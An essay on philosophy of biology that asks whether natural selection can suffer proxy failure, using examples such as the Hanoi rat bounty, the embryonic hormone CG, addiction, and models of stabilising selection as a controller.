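# Can natural selection itself suffer proxy failure?

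## What is proxy failure, and how does natural selection produce systems prone to it?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences cause some variants to leave more descendants than others. Proxy failure occurs when a measure diverges from the goal it stands in for, as when a school raises its exam scores without teaching its pupils more. Natural selection has produced many animals, organs and brain circuits that rely on proxies. A peahen, for example, cannot see how healthy her chicks will be, so she judges a peacock by his tail. Such proxies can fail in much the same way as exam scores do. Whether natural selection itself can fail like this is harder to answer and depends a good deal on what one takes selection to be.

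### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection needs three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that differ (inheritance). And the differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differential reproduction). When all three hold, the population changes without anyone choosing. If any one is missing, the process stops. For example, an animal that happens on a rich patch of food may raise twice as many young as its neighbour, but the next generation will look like the last because the young do not inherit their parent's luck.

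Fitness, in its simplest sense, is a variant's expected success in leaving descendants. It is defined by expected success because chance events, such as a lightning strike, can kill an animal without making it any less fit. Small differences in fitness add up quickly. Suppose that two variants in a large population breed true, one leaving 1.1 offspring on average and the other 1.0, and that the fitter variant starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of the fitter variant to the other grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. After 48 generations the two are about equally common, and after 100 the fitter variant makes up more than 99% of the population. Smaller advantages have the same effect but take longer.

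### Regulators, goals, agents and proxies

In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began to pay rat catchers for every dead rat. The corpses piled up, so the officials switched to paying for tails, and they opened the scheme to the whole city at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon people noticed rats without tails in the streets, perhaps because the catchers had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

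Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers in other fields found the same pattern and gave it other names. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) gathered cases from government, schools, machine learning, ecology and neuroscience and argued that a single mechanism causes them all. They modelled the term "proxy failure" on "market failure" because the proxy usually diverges from the goal only in part.

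The scheme has four parts. A *regulator* is the part of a system that rewards or selects others in pursuit of an apparent goal. The *goal* is the state the regulator seeks to establish. An *agent* is whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and a *proxy* is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the people handing in tails were the agents, and the number of tails was the proxy. Among peafowl, the regulator is the population of choosy hens, which need no conscious policy to fill this role. The agents are the cocks, which the hens reward with matings, and the goal is healthy offspring.

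The word "apparent" matters because a peahen may act as if she were maximising the fitness of her young without having that aim in mind. Biologists call this kind of description teleonomy. One attributes a goal to a system because doing so explains its behaviour simply, and leaves open whether the goal is explicitly represented anywhere. But a claim that a proxy has failed always refers to a particular goal, and choosing a different goal can make the failure vanish. A tumour's growth is a failure if the goal is the patient's health, but not if the goal is the cancer cell's proliferation. John and colleagues accept this and deny that any system has one correct goal. That seems right, but it means that a claim of proxy failure is only as good as the case for the goal it assumes. That case is easy to make for rat control, where the officials had announced what they wanted, and harder where nobody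 has stated a goal.

### Why regulators need proxies at all

One might hope that a regulator could reward progress towards the goal directly. John and colleagues give three reasons why it usually can't.

The obvious reason a regulator relies on a proxy is limited legibility, because it cannot observe the goal directly or cannot do so easily enough. Officials in Hanoi could not continuously count the city's rats. Even with a perfect count, they would not have known whom to pay, because a fall in the total does not show who caused it.

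Proxies are also imperfect because prediction is limited. To track a complicated goal perfectly, a proxy would have to account for every consequence of everything an agent might do, including in new circumstances, and no finite brain or institution has a model that complete.

The last reason is the need to rank options. A regulator that must consistently pick the better of any two candidates has to place them in an order, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. One can then describe its choices with a single number for each candidate, however many observations went into that number. This explains why the proxy tends to be a single scale on which agents can score higher or lower. Only the other two reasons, the limits on legibility and prediction, explain why that scale would be wrong.

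All of this applies to anything that natural selection builds. An organism can't know in advance how many descendants it will have, so it responds to cues that went along with successful reproduction in its ancestors' lives. Organisms that responded to better cues left more descendants. As a result, most animals have evolved to avoid predators, find food, attract mates and feed their young, and each of these tasks relies on further cues. Finding food, for instance, depends partly on sweetness, which depends on whether a molecule fits a receptor on the tongue. Sugar fits this receptor, but so does aspartame, an artificial sweetener that tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar and provides almost no energy at the doses people use.

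### What creates the pressure

An imperfect proxy can work well for a long time. According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when two conditions are both met. First, the regulator must give feedback based on the proxy, and that feedback must have consequences for the agents. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain causal routes to the proxy that bypass the goal.

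The Hanoi scheme shows how these combine. Killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail served both the proxy and the goal. Clearing away the refuse that rats feed on would have served the goal but produced no tails. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat produced a tail but did nothing for the goal, and farming rats worked against the goal by adding more of them. Officials paid one cent per tail however it was obtained, so effort moved towards the easiest ways to get tails and away from useful work that earned nothing. The easiest way often skips the goal, because achieving the goal usually takes more work.

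The incentive also leads agents into situations where the proxy is no longer linked to the goal. Before people were paid for rat tails, nobody had a reason to farm rats, so a tail was good evidence that a rat in the city had died. The reward gave people a reason to farm rats, which made that evidence unreliable.

John and colleagues propose that the more complex the causal network, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to reach the goal. They say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. It is plausible, but they give no measure of what counts as "sufficiently complex", so the condition is much easier to confirm after a proxy has failed than before.

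Pressure on a proxy often doesn't make it fail. Some proxies, which biologists call index signals, resist because the quality they indicate physically produces them. Others inflate, so that every agent produces more and the regulator demands more, but the ranking of the agents stays roughly as informative as it was. The regulator may also tolerate a noisy proxy if a better one would require too many resources.

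### Failure without anyone cheating

The two conditions for proxy failure do not require anyone to scheme, although people often describe it with words like "gaming" and "hacking". Agents can be entirely passive, provided they differ in how much of the proxy they produce and the regulator favours the high scorers. If the differences are also heritable, and the regulator's choice affects who reproduces, the agents meet the three conditions of natural selection. Any inherited trait that raises the proxy will then spread, at the compounding rate described above, whether or not it serves the goal. Oliver Braganza, one of the four authors, remarked in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the inflation happens even though peacocks do not cheat on purpose.

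Red plumage is a good example of a proxy that can fail. In many birds the red comes from carotenoids, pigments that a male obtains and processes better when he is in good condition, and females prefer redder males. Some male birds have evolved feather structures that make the colour look stronger with no extra pigment, and the females can't always tell the difference. This happened without any bird planning it, because males that happened to have such feathers got more matings.

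Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats. In 1920 the zoologist Carl Hartman observed 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats in their mother's pouch. The slower ones die, so speed to the teat works as a test of vigour. John and colleagues interpret the newborns' exceptionally strong forearms as an overinvestment in this test, at the expense of the rest of the body. That interpretation is reasonable but a bit loose, because a newborn that has to crawl to a pouch needs strong forearms anyway, and the observation does not show how much of the strength is surplus.

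### Open and closed failure

Several researchers who published comments on the article gave examples of proxies that were poor even though nobody had corrupted them. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor from the start for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from *closed* proxy failure, in which the proxy got worse because agents or regulators optimised it. Their original theory covers only closed failure, and "proxy failure" without the word "open" refers to that kind.

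The distinction matters because the remedies can be opposite. Relying more heavily on a crude proxy that points roughly toward the goal may do more good, but heavier reliance makes closed failure worse.

The distinction between open and closed failure is not always easy to apply. A psychological test may capture a trait badly because the trait is hard to observe, which is open failure. But suppose journals then prefer scores that are simple to report, and researchers competing for publication stop doing the slow work of checking what the tests measure. Competition has then made the measures worse, so the failure is closed. Warning colours raise a similar difficulty. Predators learn or evolve to avoid the bright patterns of poisonous prey, and harmless species come to resemble the poisonous ones. John and colleagues discuss this mimicry among the open cases, as an outsider's exploitation of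 a signal between two other parties. But the predators' own avoidance gives the mimics their advantage, so the failure could equally be called closed. The classification depends largely on whether the mimics count as part of the system.

### A hormone test in early pregnancy

In pregnancy, biologists can trace the process down to particular genes. McCoy and Haig, in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), argue that a mother's body screens early embryos for quality and that embryos have evolved to pass the screening whatever their quality. (McCoy is also one of the four authors of the regulator scheme.)

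The interests of mother and embryo overlap but are not identical. Pregnancy uses a lot of a mother's resources, so if she loses a poor embryo, she can put what she saves into a better one later, and she saves more the earlier the loss happens. The embryo has only one chance, so a gene that gets it through the screening can spread even when the mother would have left more descendants by starting again. Estimates of the share of human embryos that die in the first month after conception range from at least 22% to more than 70%.

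Progesterone is the hormone that maintains the lining of the womb. For roughly the first seven weeks, a human pregnancy depends on progesterone from the corpus luteum, a structure that forms in the ovary from the follicle that released the egg. The corpus luteum makes progesterone in response to luteinising hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. Ancestrally, the mother's body controlled both the LH and the progesterone. If her LH fell below what the corpus luteum needed, progesterone dropped and she shed the lining along with the embryo.

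In monkeys and apes, and separately in horses and their relatives, early embryos then evolved to release a hormone called chorionic gonadotropin (CG) into the mother's blood. CG resembles LH chemically and acts on the corpus luteum in the same way, so an embryo that makes enough CG can keep the pregnancy going after the mother's LH drops. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began simply as a forged LH signal that overrode whatever screening existed before.

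To make CG, an embryo has to build a protein and attach sugars to it correctly, which a badly defective embryo will probably do poorly. The level of CG therefore carried some information about the embryo's quality, and mothers could then use that information by requiring a lot of CG. The amount of LH (or of CG in its place) that the human corpus luteum needs does rise steeply after ovulation, and an embryo must now produce a great deal of hormone within about two weeks to prevent menstruation. Here the mother is the regulator, healthy offspring are the goal, the embryos are the agents and CG is the proxy.

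Once CG was the test, any heritable change that raised its level gave an embryo an advantage. McCoy and Haig point to two such changes. The first is gene duplication. A single set of human chromosomes carries six copies of the gene for CG's beta chain, compared with three in a rhesus macaque. The second is an extra tail on the molecule, which LH lacks and which makes CG last longer in the blood. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while figures for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. At a constant rate of production, a hormone's level settles in proportion to its half-life, so even the shortest figure for CG means about 26 times as much hormone in the blood. Neither change makes the embryo healthier. Horse CG has a similar tail, and horses clear LH from the blood 5.7 times as fast as CG.

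Mothers are expected to respond by raising the threshold again. In a simple model, let an embryo's hormone score be *P* = *G* + *N*, where *G* is its quality and *N* is everything else that affects the score. Measure both from the population average, and suppose they are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then an embryo with score *p* has an expected quality of *p*/2, because on average half of any surplus comes from *N*. Now let a gene duplication spread until it adds a fixed amount *d* to every embryo's score. An embryo that scores *p* now has an expected quality of only (*p* − *d*)/2, and a mother with the old threshold keeps embryos that she would once have lost. If the threshold also rises by *d*, the test works as well as before, but with more hormone. The more serious problem arises while only some embryos carry the duplication, because a high score may then reflect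 either good health or just the extra gene copy, and no threshold can separate the two.

McCoy and Haig call repeated rounds of this the proxy treadmill. It would explain why human embryos now produce such large quantities of CG. It also predicts that signals become more elaborate as well as larger, since regulators can add new tests to the old ones.

The embryo's side of this story is better supported, because the gene copies and half-lives can be measured. The mother's side rests more on inference. McCoy and Haig present the raised threshold as a predicted countermeasure, and their main evidence for it is that the steep rise in the amount of LH that pregnancy requires does not occur in mammals whose embryos make no CG. They also predict rapid evolution in the parts of the mother's receptors that bind these hormones, which would be a sharper test. It is also unclear how much the proxy has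 failed by now, since the test can still weed out the worst embryos even after hormone levels have inflated enormously.

### The same failure inside one brain

Addiction shows the pattern on a much shorter timescale. A brain has to divide limited time, energy and attention among actions and stimuli, and it relies heavily on dopamine, a chemical that neurons release in bursts when something turns out better than expected. John and colleagues follow research that treats dopamine as closer to an estimate of value than to a signal of pleasure. The bursts strengthen the connections that represent what the animal has just done or perceived, making the animal more likely to do the same again. Here the regulator is a circuit that sets priorities among behaviours, the agents are the competing neural representations, dopamine is the proxy, and the goal is the organism's fitness or wellbeing.

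Many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, raising the proxy without any of the benefits that dopamine normally accompanies. The representations involved in drug use grow stronger at the expense of others. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine overall, so the user needs larger doses and finds food, work and company much less appealing. This is a clear case of proxy failure without intent, because a pattern of neural connections has no intentions.

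Addiction also shows how much a diagnosis of proxy failure depends on the choice of goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' behaviour reveals what they prefer. If they are right, there is no failure to explain. Anyone who calls addiction a proxy failure has to hold that behaviour can fail to serve a person's wellbeing or an organism's fitness, which is hard to deny when the goal is fitness.

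Natural selection built both the mother's hormone test and the dopamine system. Both can fail, but selection continues to act on the regulator in each case. Mothers whose bodies kept too many poor embryos left fewer descendants, so the test could improve. John and colleagues argue more generally that selection on a regulator limits how far its proxy can drift. They also place natural selection at the top of the hierarchy, as the regulator of all living creatures, with the transmission of genetic material as its goal. No higher regulator can correct it if it drifts, although the philosopher Tuomas Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, held that it cannot suffer proxy failure at all.

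## Why might natural selection be exempt?

Pernu makes the exemption claim in one sentence at the end of a short commentary on the article by John and colleagues. Pernu's reason is that selection does not take part in competition but provides "the very conceptual basis of it". Most of the support for this appears earlier in the commentary, but Pernu never sets it out as an argument, so the argument below is partly a reconstruction.

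1. Proxy failure happens when one adaptive controller tries to control another, and the other changes in response in a way that corrupts the signal between them.
2. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the more encompassing system from which one judges it.
3. Organisms and evolutionary processes form a hierarchy of control systems, and natural selection is the most general controller in it.
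4. Natural selection does not compete. It provides the conceptual basis of competition.
5. So natural selection cannot suffer proxy failure.

The conclusion requires the further assumption that only something that competes can suffer proxy failure, which is doubtful.

### Two controllers and a signal

Pernu thought that words like "goal" and "agent" were misleading in a theory meant to cover hormones as well as governments, and turned to control theory for more basic concepts. A controller compares a measured state with a target state and acts to reduce the difference. A simple thermostat does this by a fixed rule. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own settings, because the system it controls is not fully known or keeps changing. Engineers first developed adaptive controllers for supersonic flight, where the same movement of a control surface can have very different effects at different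 speeds.

In these terms, a proxy is the signal a controller uses to track the state of its target. If a thermometer breaks and the heating stays on, the signal has failed, but Pernu would not call that proxy failure, because the room did not adapt to the thermostat. The target must also be adaptive, so that it and the controller keep adjusting to each other. The hormone test in early pregnancy fits this well, at least if mothers evolved to require more hormone as embryos evolved to produce more.

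A single embryo, however, either makes enough hormone or dies. Embryos adapt to the test only as a population, over many generations, through natural selection. The population of mothers also adapts through natural selection. This may be the best case for Pernu's view, because selection is the process by which both parties adjust rather than one of the parties. The example also stretches the engineering vocabulary a good deal. Pernu accepts that "adaptive" means something different in each field. For a biologist, an adaptation is a trait that emerged because it raised fitness, while an engineer's adaptive controller has a fixed set of parameters whose values vary with conditions. Pernu regards making the idea precise enough for both fields as an open problem.

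Proxy failure can also occur without an adaptive target. John and colleagues discuss a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who pointed out in 2018 that when candidates are chosen for their high scores on a noisy measure, their quality tends to fall short of those scores. In the model from the hormone test, a candidate's score is its quality plus an unrelated and equally variable amount. If a regulator picks the top scorer out of 100 candidates, the winner's score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the average, but its quality only about 1.8 above. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. Stronger selection widens the gap between score and quality, even though no candidate has responded to anything.

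Pernu could answer that this example is just signal failure. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it narrows the exemption to failures in which the target responds, and selection might still suffer from others. The example is also milder than the Hanoi rat farms, because choosing more strictly still improves the winner's quality.

### Judging from a wider system

Like John and colleagues, Pernu thinks that whether something has failed depends on whose goal is being considered. Addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, but the dopamine system, taken on its own, is working as it should. Pernu adds that one can tell which of two coupled systems controls the other only from the perspective of a larger system that includes both.

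This suggests an argument for the exemption that does not depend on competition. If selection is the most general controller, there is no broader system from which anyone could judge that it had failed. Pernu doesn't make this argument explicitly, and it is not clear that it would support the exemption. Nobody could judge that selection had succeeded, either. Having no higher authority also doesn't make a system unable to err. A country's highest court can misread the law even though no other court can overturn its ruling, because the law is not simply whatever that court decides. Whether selection can fail likewise depends on whether any standard exists apart from what selection in fact produces.

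In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), Braganza, John and colleagues replied to the commentaries on their original article. They welcomed control theory as a research programme and said that a hierarchy of control systems was just what they had been trying to describe. But they doubted that a goal should always be assessed from the encompassing level. Their counterexample is a company that makes its product addictive. The economy encompasses the individual customer, and at the level of the economy the product is a success because it raises profits. They think the customer's goals should take priority here, even though the customer is lower in the hierarchy.

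I think, to the extent that one can separate the issues, this is right about priority but does not settle what Pernu was asking.

Whose goal deserves priority is a moral question, while Pernu wanted to know which system controls which. The reply may also read Pernu too strictly, since the commentary's abstract ties success and failure to the wider view one "can adopt", which leaves room for choice. Still, if it is sometimes right to judge from a lower level, selection's position at the top of the hierarchy does not exempt it, because one could judge it by what happens to the organisms or species below.

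### Can a controller also be the basis of competition?

Pernu describes selection as the most general controller and, in the next sentence, as the conceptual basis of competition. Only the first description makes selection something that acts. That description has some precedent, since Alfred Russel Wallace compared selection to a steam-engine governor in 1858.

In a marathon, the rule that the first runner to complete the course wins is part of what makes the event a race, so nobody can trick the rule and it can't produce the wrong winner. The officials who watch the runners and announce the result can be fooled, for example by a runner who covers part of the course by train. If selection is like the officials, it is a controller but can go wrong, whereas if it is like the rule, it can't go wrong but controls nothing. Pernu's argument seems to need selection to be a controller that can't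 go wrong.

Treating selection as a controller also creates a problem for the exemption claim. Braganza and colleagues ask what the target state of an adaptive controller could be, if not a goal. They were defending their own vocabulary and did not address the exemption claim directly, but their question matters here because a controller with a target state can fall short of it. Pernu thinks it reasonable to assume that proxy failure occurs in all real, natural processes. Selection is a natural process, so exempting it requires a special reason.

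A defender of Pernu might distinguish the process of selection, which is the actual births and deaths in a population, from the principle that variants with higher fitness tend to become more common. No organism can game that principle, but the same defence would exempt almost anything from proxy failure. No company can game the principle that profitable companies tend to survive, yet profit can be a bad measure of what a company does for its customers.

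Staying out of a competition also doesn't protect a regulator from proxy failure. The officials in Hanoi set the terms on which other people competed for the bounty, without competing for it themselves, and their proxy failed badly. Peahens likewise set the terms on which peacocks compete. One could use "competition" more broadly, for any conflict between a regulator and what it regulates, and then the officials did compete with the people farming rats. But to claim that selection stays out of competition in that sense, one would have to show that no organism ever adapts in a way that works against selection's goal, if it has one.

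It is also not obvious that competition gets its meaning from selection. Two genetically identical seedlings in one pot compete for light, although selection cannot favour either because they have no heritable differences. Selection can also happen without competition, since a variant that leaves 1.1 offspring will overtake one that leaves 1.0 even if food is unlimited and neither harms the other. Selection does determine relative success, meaning which variant's share of the population grows. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, and it suggests a different argument for the exemption, that the result of selection is also the standard for judging that result.

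### The proxy cascade

John and colleagues also put selection at the top of the hierarchy. They were mainly interested in how a regulator at the top limits failures at lower levels, an effect they call the proxy cascade.

Their example is a firm whose managers want profit and use sales revenue as a proxy for it. The sales department adopts revenue as its goal and gives its staff a proxy for revenue, the number of telephone calls they make. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Suppose a salesperson makes 40 calls a day and sells to one customer in 20, which is two sales. If they then cut every call short, they make 100 calls a day but sell to only one customer in 100, so their sales halve. The department can cheat too, for instance by inflating its revenue with an accounting trick.

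Both failures reduce profit, and an unprofitable firm eventually goes bankrupt. This gives managers a reason to check the revenue figures, and a department that has to produce real revenue has a reason to check what its staff do on the phone. If nobody checks, the firm may disappear, along with its bad proxies. Market pressure therefore reaches levels of the firm that aren't directly exposed to the market. John and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that faced no such pressure. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made millions of flimsy ones, and when they switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail.

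Natural selection would work the same way on a peacock's tail. Hens may favour ever larger tails, but a cock whose tail is too large will not live to mate. Braganza and colleagues call this a hard constraint and say it is difficult to dispute. But the constraint is absolute only in extreme cases. A firm can waste a lot of money on useless calls and stay profitable, particularly if its rivals do the same, and a tail can be a heavy burden without being fatal. John and colleagues themselves present the biological version as an initial idea that needs much more research.

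The cascade also doesn't keep the top-level measure in line with any goal beyond it. Market selection may keep telephone calls roughly in line with profit without keeping profit in line with human welfare, and John and colleagues count the gap between profit and welfare as a proxy failure in its own right. Their table of about two dozen examples includes one with the market as regulator, prosperity and wellbeing as the goal, and profit and GDP as proxies, but none with natural selection as the regulator.

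Such a row is hard to fill in. The agents would be living creatures and the goal would be to pass on genetic material, but it is unclear what the proxy would be. Organisms pursue reproduction through proxies such as finding food and escaping predators, but selection favours these only insofar as they help organisms leave descendants. A variant spreads by leaving descendants, which looks like the goal itself. If there is no proxy, there can be no proxy failure, and Pernu's conclusion follows from John and colleagues' scheme without any premise about competition. But offspring in the next generation might be a proxy for descendants in the distant future. In that case the two could diverge, and no higher regulator would limit the damage.

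Selfish genetic elements show why the choice of goal matters. These are stretches of DNA that get into more than their fair share of an organism's offspring, sometimes harming the organism. John and colleagues describe them as having hacked reproduction by jumping up a level to the goal of transmitting genetic information. That is the goal they assign to natural selection, so the element has succeeded by that measure even though the organism's proxy has failed.

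### A verdict known only afterwards

The evolutionary biologist David Haig, who worked on the hormone test with McCoy, offered a separate reason why selection might be hard to game. His *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice* (2024), another commentary on the article by John and colleagues, is mostly about how people judge one another's work. Students often ask for a detailed marking scheme, and once they have it they can aim for the marks instead of doing good work. A teacher who relies on personal judgement is harder to game but has more freedom to be unfair.

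Haig observed that markets and natural selection reveal very little about their criteria in advance. Fitness becomes apparent only after the fact, and what worked in the past is an imperfect guide to what will work next. Legibility here refers to how easily agents can see the criteria, whereas the problem in the original article was that a regulator cannot easily observe its goal.

Hidden criteria are much more of an obstacle for a student, who has to plan, than for a lineage, which doesn't. Extra copies of the hormone gene could spread even though no embryo knew what its mother's body was testing. Blind trial and error only requires the criteria to stay the same long enough for successful variants to accumulate, and they often do, or there would be few adaptations. Haig's point therefore explains why nobody can reliably outguess selection, but not why variants could not exploit it by accident.

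Haig also remarks that fitness is not a proxy for anything else, which supports the exemption more strongly. If that is right, there is no gap between measure and goal to exploit. Haig adds that selection favours short-term genetic advantages and does not guarantee a lineage's long-term survival. The two remarks are consistent only if long-term survival was never the goal.

### Three meanings of "exempt"

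The claim that selection is exempt from proxy failure can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

Natural selection might be exempt from proxy failure because it has no goal to miss. Perhaps "selection" is only a name for what happens when some variants outreproduce others, in which case it can no more fail than a landslide can. This view offers the most secure form of exemption but also the least impressive, since something with no goal can't succeed either. It is also incompatible with calling selection a controller.

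Or it may mean that selection has a goal that is identical to its measure. If the officials in Hanoi had wanted only rat tails, the rat farms would have served their goal. Likewise, if the goal is to leave descendants and variants spread by leaving descendants, the measure cannot diverge from the goal. But this argument depends on using the same definition of descendants throughout. Leaving descendants in the next generation is not the same as having descendants in a thousand generations, and a definition that switches between the two could hide a real divergence.

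The strongest version of the claim is that nothing can game selection, even if its measure and its goal are distinct. This is an empirical claim, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. Suppose a new variant of some grazing animal outbreeds its rivals by eating more, and its descendants strip the pasture until the whole population starves. If selection has no goal, the extinction does not count as a failure. If the goal is a growing share of the population, the variant succeeded until the population died out. But if the goal is for the animals' genetic material to persist, the variant scored well on the measure and prevented the goal from being met.

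## Is natural selection a controller outside the competition?

Pernu's claim depends on describing selection as the most general controller in nature and as taking no part in competition. Both descriptions can be checked against what biologists know about how populations change.

### Wallace's governor

The comparison between natural selection and a control device is as old as the theory. In his 1858 paper *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, Wallace tried to explain why weakness in one set of organs often accompanies strength in another. Birds with weak feet, for example, tend to have powerful wings, and animals without weapons tend to run fast. He argued that animals with an uncompensated weakness die out before the weakness can grow large. He likened this process to the governor of a steam engine, which "checks and corrects any irregularities almost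 before they become evident". Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who helped to found cybernetics, later recognised this as a negative feedback loop, in which a departure from balance sets off a change that reduces it.

A steam engine's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine's shaft. When the load increases, the engine slows, the balls drop, and a linkage lets in more steam. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the linkage lets in less. According to *When does a control system compute?* (2026), the device dates from the 17th century, when it kept windmills from driving their millstones too fast in high winds, which could scorch the grain or ignite the flour dust. James Watt later adapted it for steam engines. *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* (2014) describes it as a closed loop, because the spin of the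 balls both depends on the steam flow and controls it.

A controller's parts are easy to tell apart in a thermostat. A dial holds the target temperature, a thermometer acts as the sensor, and a switch compares the two and turns the boiler on or off. The parts are harder to tell apart in the governor, because none of them stores a target value. But an engineer can still identify the balls as the sensor and the valve as the part that acts on the engine, and can adjust the linkage to change the speed the engine settles at.

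Wallace's comparison fits only part of his own essay. His main thesis, as the title indicates, was that varieties can keep moving away from the original type without any definite limit. A governor holds an engine near one speed, but when a variant that leaves 1.1 offspring replaces one that leaves 1.0, the population does not return to an earlier state. The comparison can hold at most for *stabilising selection*, which keeps a population near some intermediate value of a trait.

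### The best case for the likeness

Suppose that a trait such as body size has a best value, the optimum, and that an individual's expected number of offspring falls away on either side of it along a bell-shaped curve. The population's average then changes each generation by

*G*(*θ* − *z*)/(*ω*² + *P*)

where *θ* is the optimum and *z* is the current average, so that *θ* − *z* is the gap between them. *P* is the variance of the trait among individuals. *G* is the part of that variance that comes from genes whose effects simply add up, which is the part that offspring reliably inherit. The width of the bell curve is *ω*, so a large *ω* means weak selection. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, uses this formula to work out where the traits of cells should end up after very long periods.

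The formula multiplies two fractions. Individuals nearer the optimum leave more offspring, so the average among parents, counting each parent once per offspring, is closer to the optimum than the whole generation's average by *P*/(*ω*² + *P*) of the gap. Offspring inherit only part of that shift, and the fraction they inherit, *G*/*P*, is called the heritability.

If *G* = 0.5, *P* = 1 and *ω*² = 9, the parents' average is 10% of the way across the gap and the offspring keep half of that, so selection closes 5% of the gap each generation. The gap halves in about 14 generations and shrinks to a tenth in about 45. These numbers are realistic. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird population, uses a mean *ω*² of 11, taken from two earlier surveys, although the estimates vary widely and many are much higher.

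If the optimum moves by 0.1 every generation, perhaps because the climate is warming, the population at first falls further behind, because it hardly responds while the gap is small. It moves faster as the gap widens. Once the gap reaches 2 units, selection shifts the average by 5% of 2, or 0.1, each generation, so the population keeps pace with the optimum but stays 2 units behind. An individual at the population's average then has about 80% of the expected success of an individual at the optimum. Kopp and Matuszewski's *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reviews the models behind this result, which all predict a constant lag as long as the optimum moves slowly enough for the population to survive.

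Some field data fit this picture. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* found that selection on the timing of seasonal events in animals was not zero and showed no trend over the years, as one would expect if the populations were trailing a steadily moving optimum. In the Norwegian river Eira, changes in water flow altered which body size was best for salmon. *Large-effect loci mediate rapid adaptation of salmon body size after river regulation* estimated that average mass lagged behind the optimum and caught up in the late 1980s, after about six salmon generations. The study's model assumed stabilising selection around an optimum that depended on water flow, which weakens it as evidence for the formula, but the model did account for 65% of the yearly variation in average mass.

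Engineers call a device a proportional controller if its correction is proportional to the error, and the governor is an early example. Stabilising selection also corrects in proportion to the error, and it lags behind a steadily moving target, as a simple proportional controller does.

### No dial and no thermometer

But a cup of tea also follows this arithmetic. Tea at 80°C in a room at 20°C might lose 5% of the temperature difference every minute, and if the room slowly warmed or cooled, the tea would follow with a lag. It does this because heat flows from hot things to cold ones, not because it contains a thermostat.

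*Optimal Control of Evolutionary Dynamics* (2008) distinguishes a control system from a merely dynamical one by whether its behaviour when left alone can be separated from its behaviour under the controls. For example, one can disconnect an engine's governor and watch the engine run without it. Stabilising selection has no such separate part. To stop it, one would have to make every body size equally good for survival and reproduction, which means changing the animals' lives.

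The optimum is also not stored anywhere. If the best beak depth for a finch on some island is 10 millimetres, that is because of the seeds it has to crack, and neither the seeds nor the finches carry a record of that depth. Nothing measures the gap between the optimum and the population's average, either. Each finch eats what it can crack and raises the young it can feed. The average appears in the formula, but in this model no finch's success depends on it. A biologist can calculate *θ* − *z* after measuring enough finches, but selection would proceed the same way if nobody did.

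The seeds give selection something like a target, as a defender of the controller view might point out, because larger seeds would raise the optimum, just as a longer linkage changes an engine's speed. But selection still lacks a sensor, because no part of the island changes its state according to how far the finches are from their optimum and then acts on them to reduce that distance.

Breeding by humans has the parts of a controller that natural selection lacks. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) uses the example of a breeder who wants pink cows, which natural selection would not favour. The breeder has a target colour, looks at the herd, and decides which animals should breed. If the herd drifts away from pink, the breeder can select more strictly. But if the light in the barn makes brown cows look pink, the breeder will choose the wrong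 cows. Natural selection has no equivalent of this error, because it doesn't depend on anything observing the herd.

If closing a gap were enough to make something a controller, mutation would be one too, yet few people would say that mutation has a target. Suppose a trait depends on many DNA sites, each with two possible states. Mutation alone would eventually bring the trait to an average set by how often each state mutates into the other. Lynch shows that mutation closes a constant fraction of the distance to that average in every generation, just as selection closes a constant fraction of the distance to the optimum. Mutation's fraction is tiny, at most about a millionth of a percent at typical mutation rates for a single DNA letter, but the equation has the same form.

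Pernu's account concerns *adaptive* controllers. According to *Control across scales* (2025), one setting they can adjust is the gain, the strength of the response to an error. Selection's gain can change too. In the worked example it is the 5%, which depends on *G*, and *G* tends to rise once the optimum starts to move. Kopp and Matuszewski report that *G* can increase up to fourfold in simulated populations with an effective size (roughly, the number of breeding individuals) above 5,000. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* found that even slow, undirected movement of the optimum can have a large effect. In its model, the extra genetic variance grows with the square root of the variance of the optimum's steps, so if the variance of the steps falls to a hundredth, the extra genetic variance falls only to a tenth.

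So a population may respond more strongly to a moving optimum than to a still one, much as an adaptive controller would. But the extra variance behind this response comes from rare gene variants becoming common as selection favours them, and it barely appears in small populations. It is a side effect of that change, and no separate mechanism adjusts the response to reduce the error.

*Optimal Control of Evolutionary Dynamics* nonetheless defends Wallace's idea and proposes that biologists can model the evolution of protein networks as a control problem if the proteins' regulatory properties evolve together with the function of the whole network. But the controls in this model would be proteins inside organisms. Like the mother's hormone test, they would be products of selection, so they would not make selection itself a controller.

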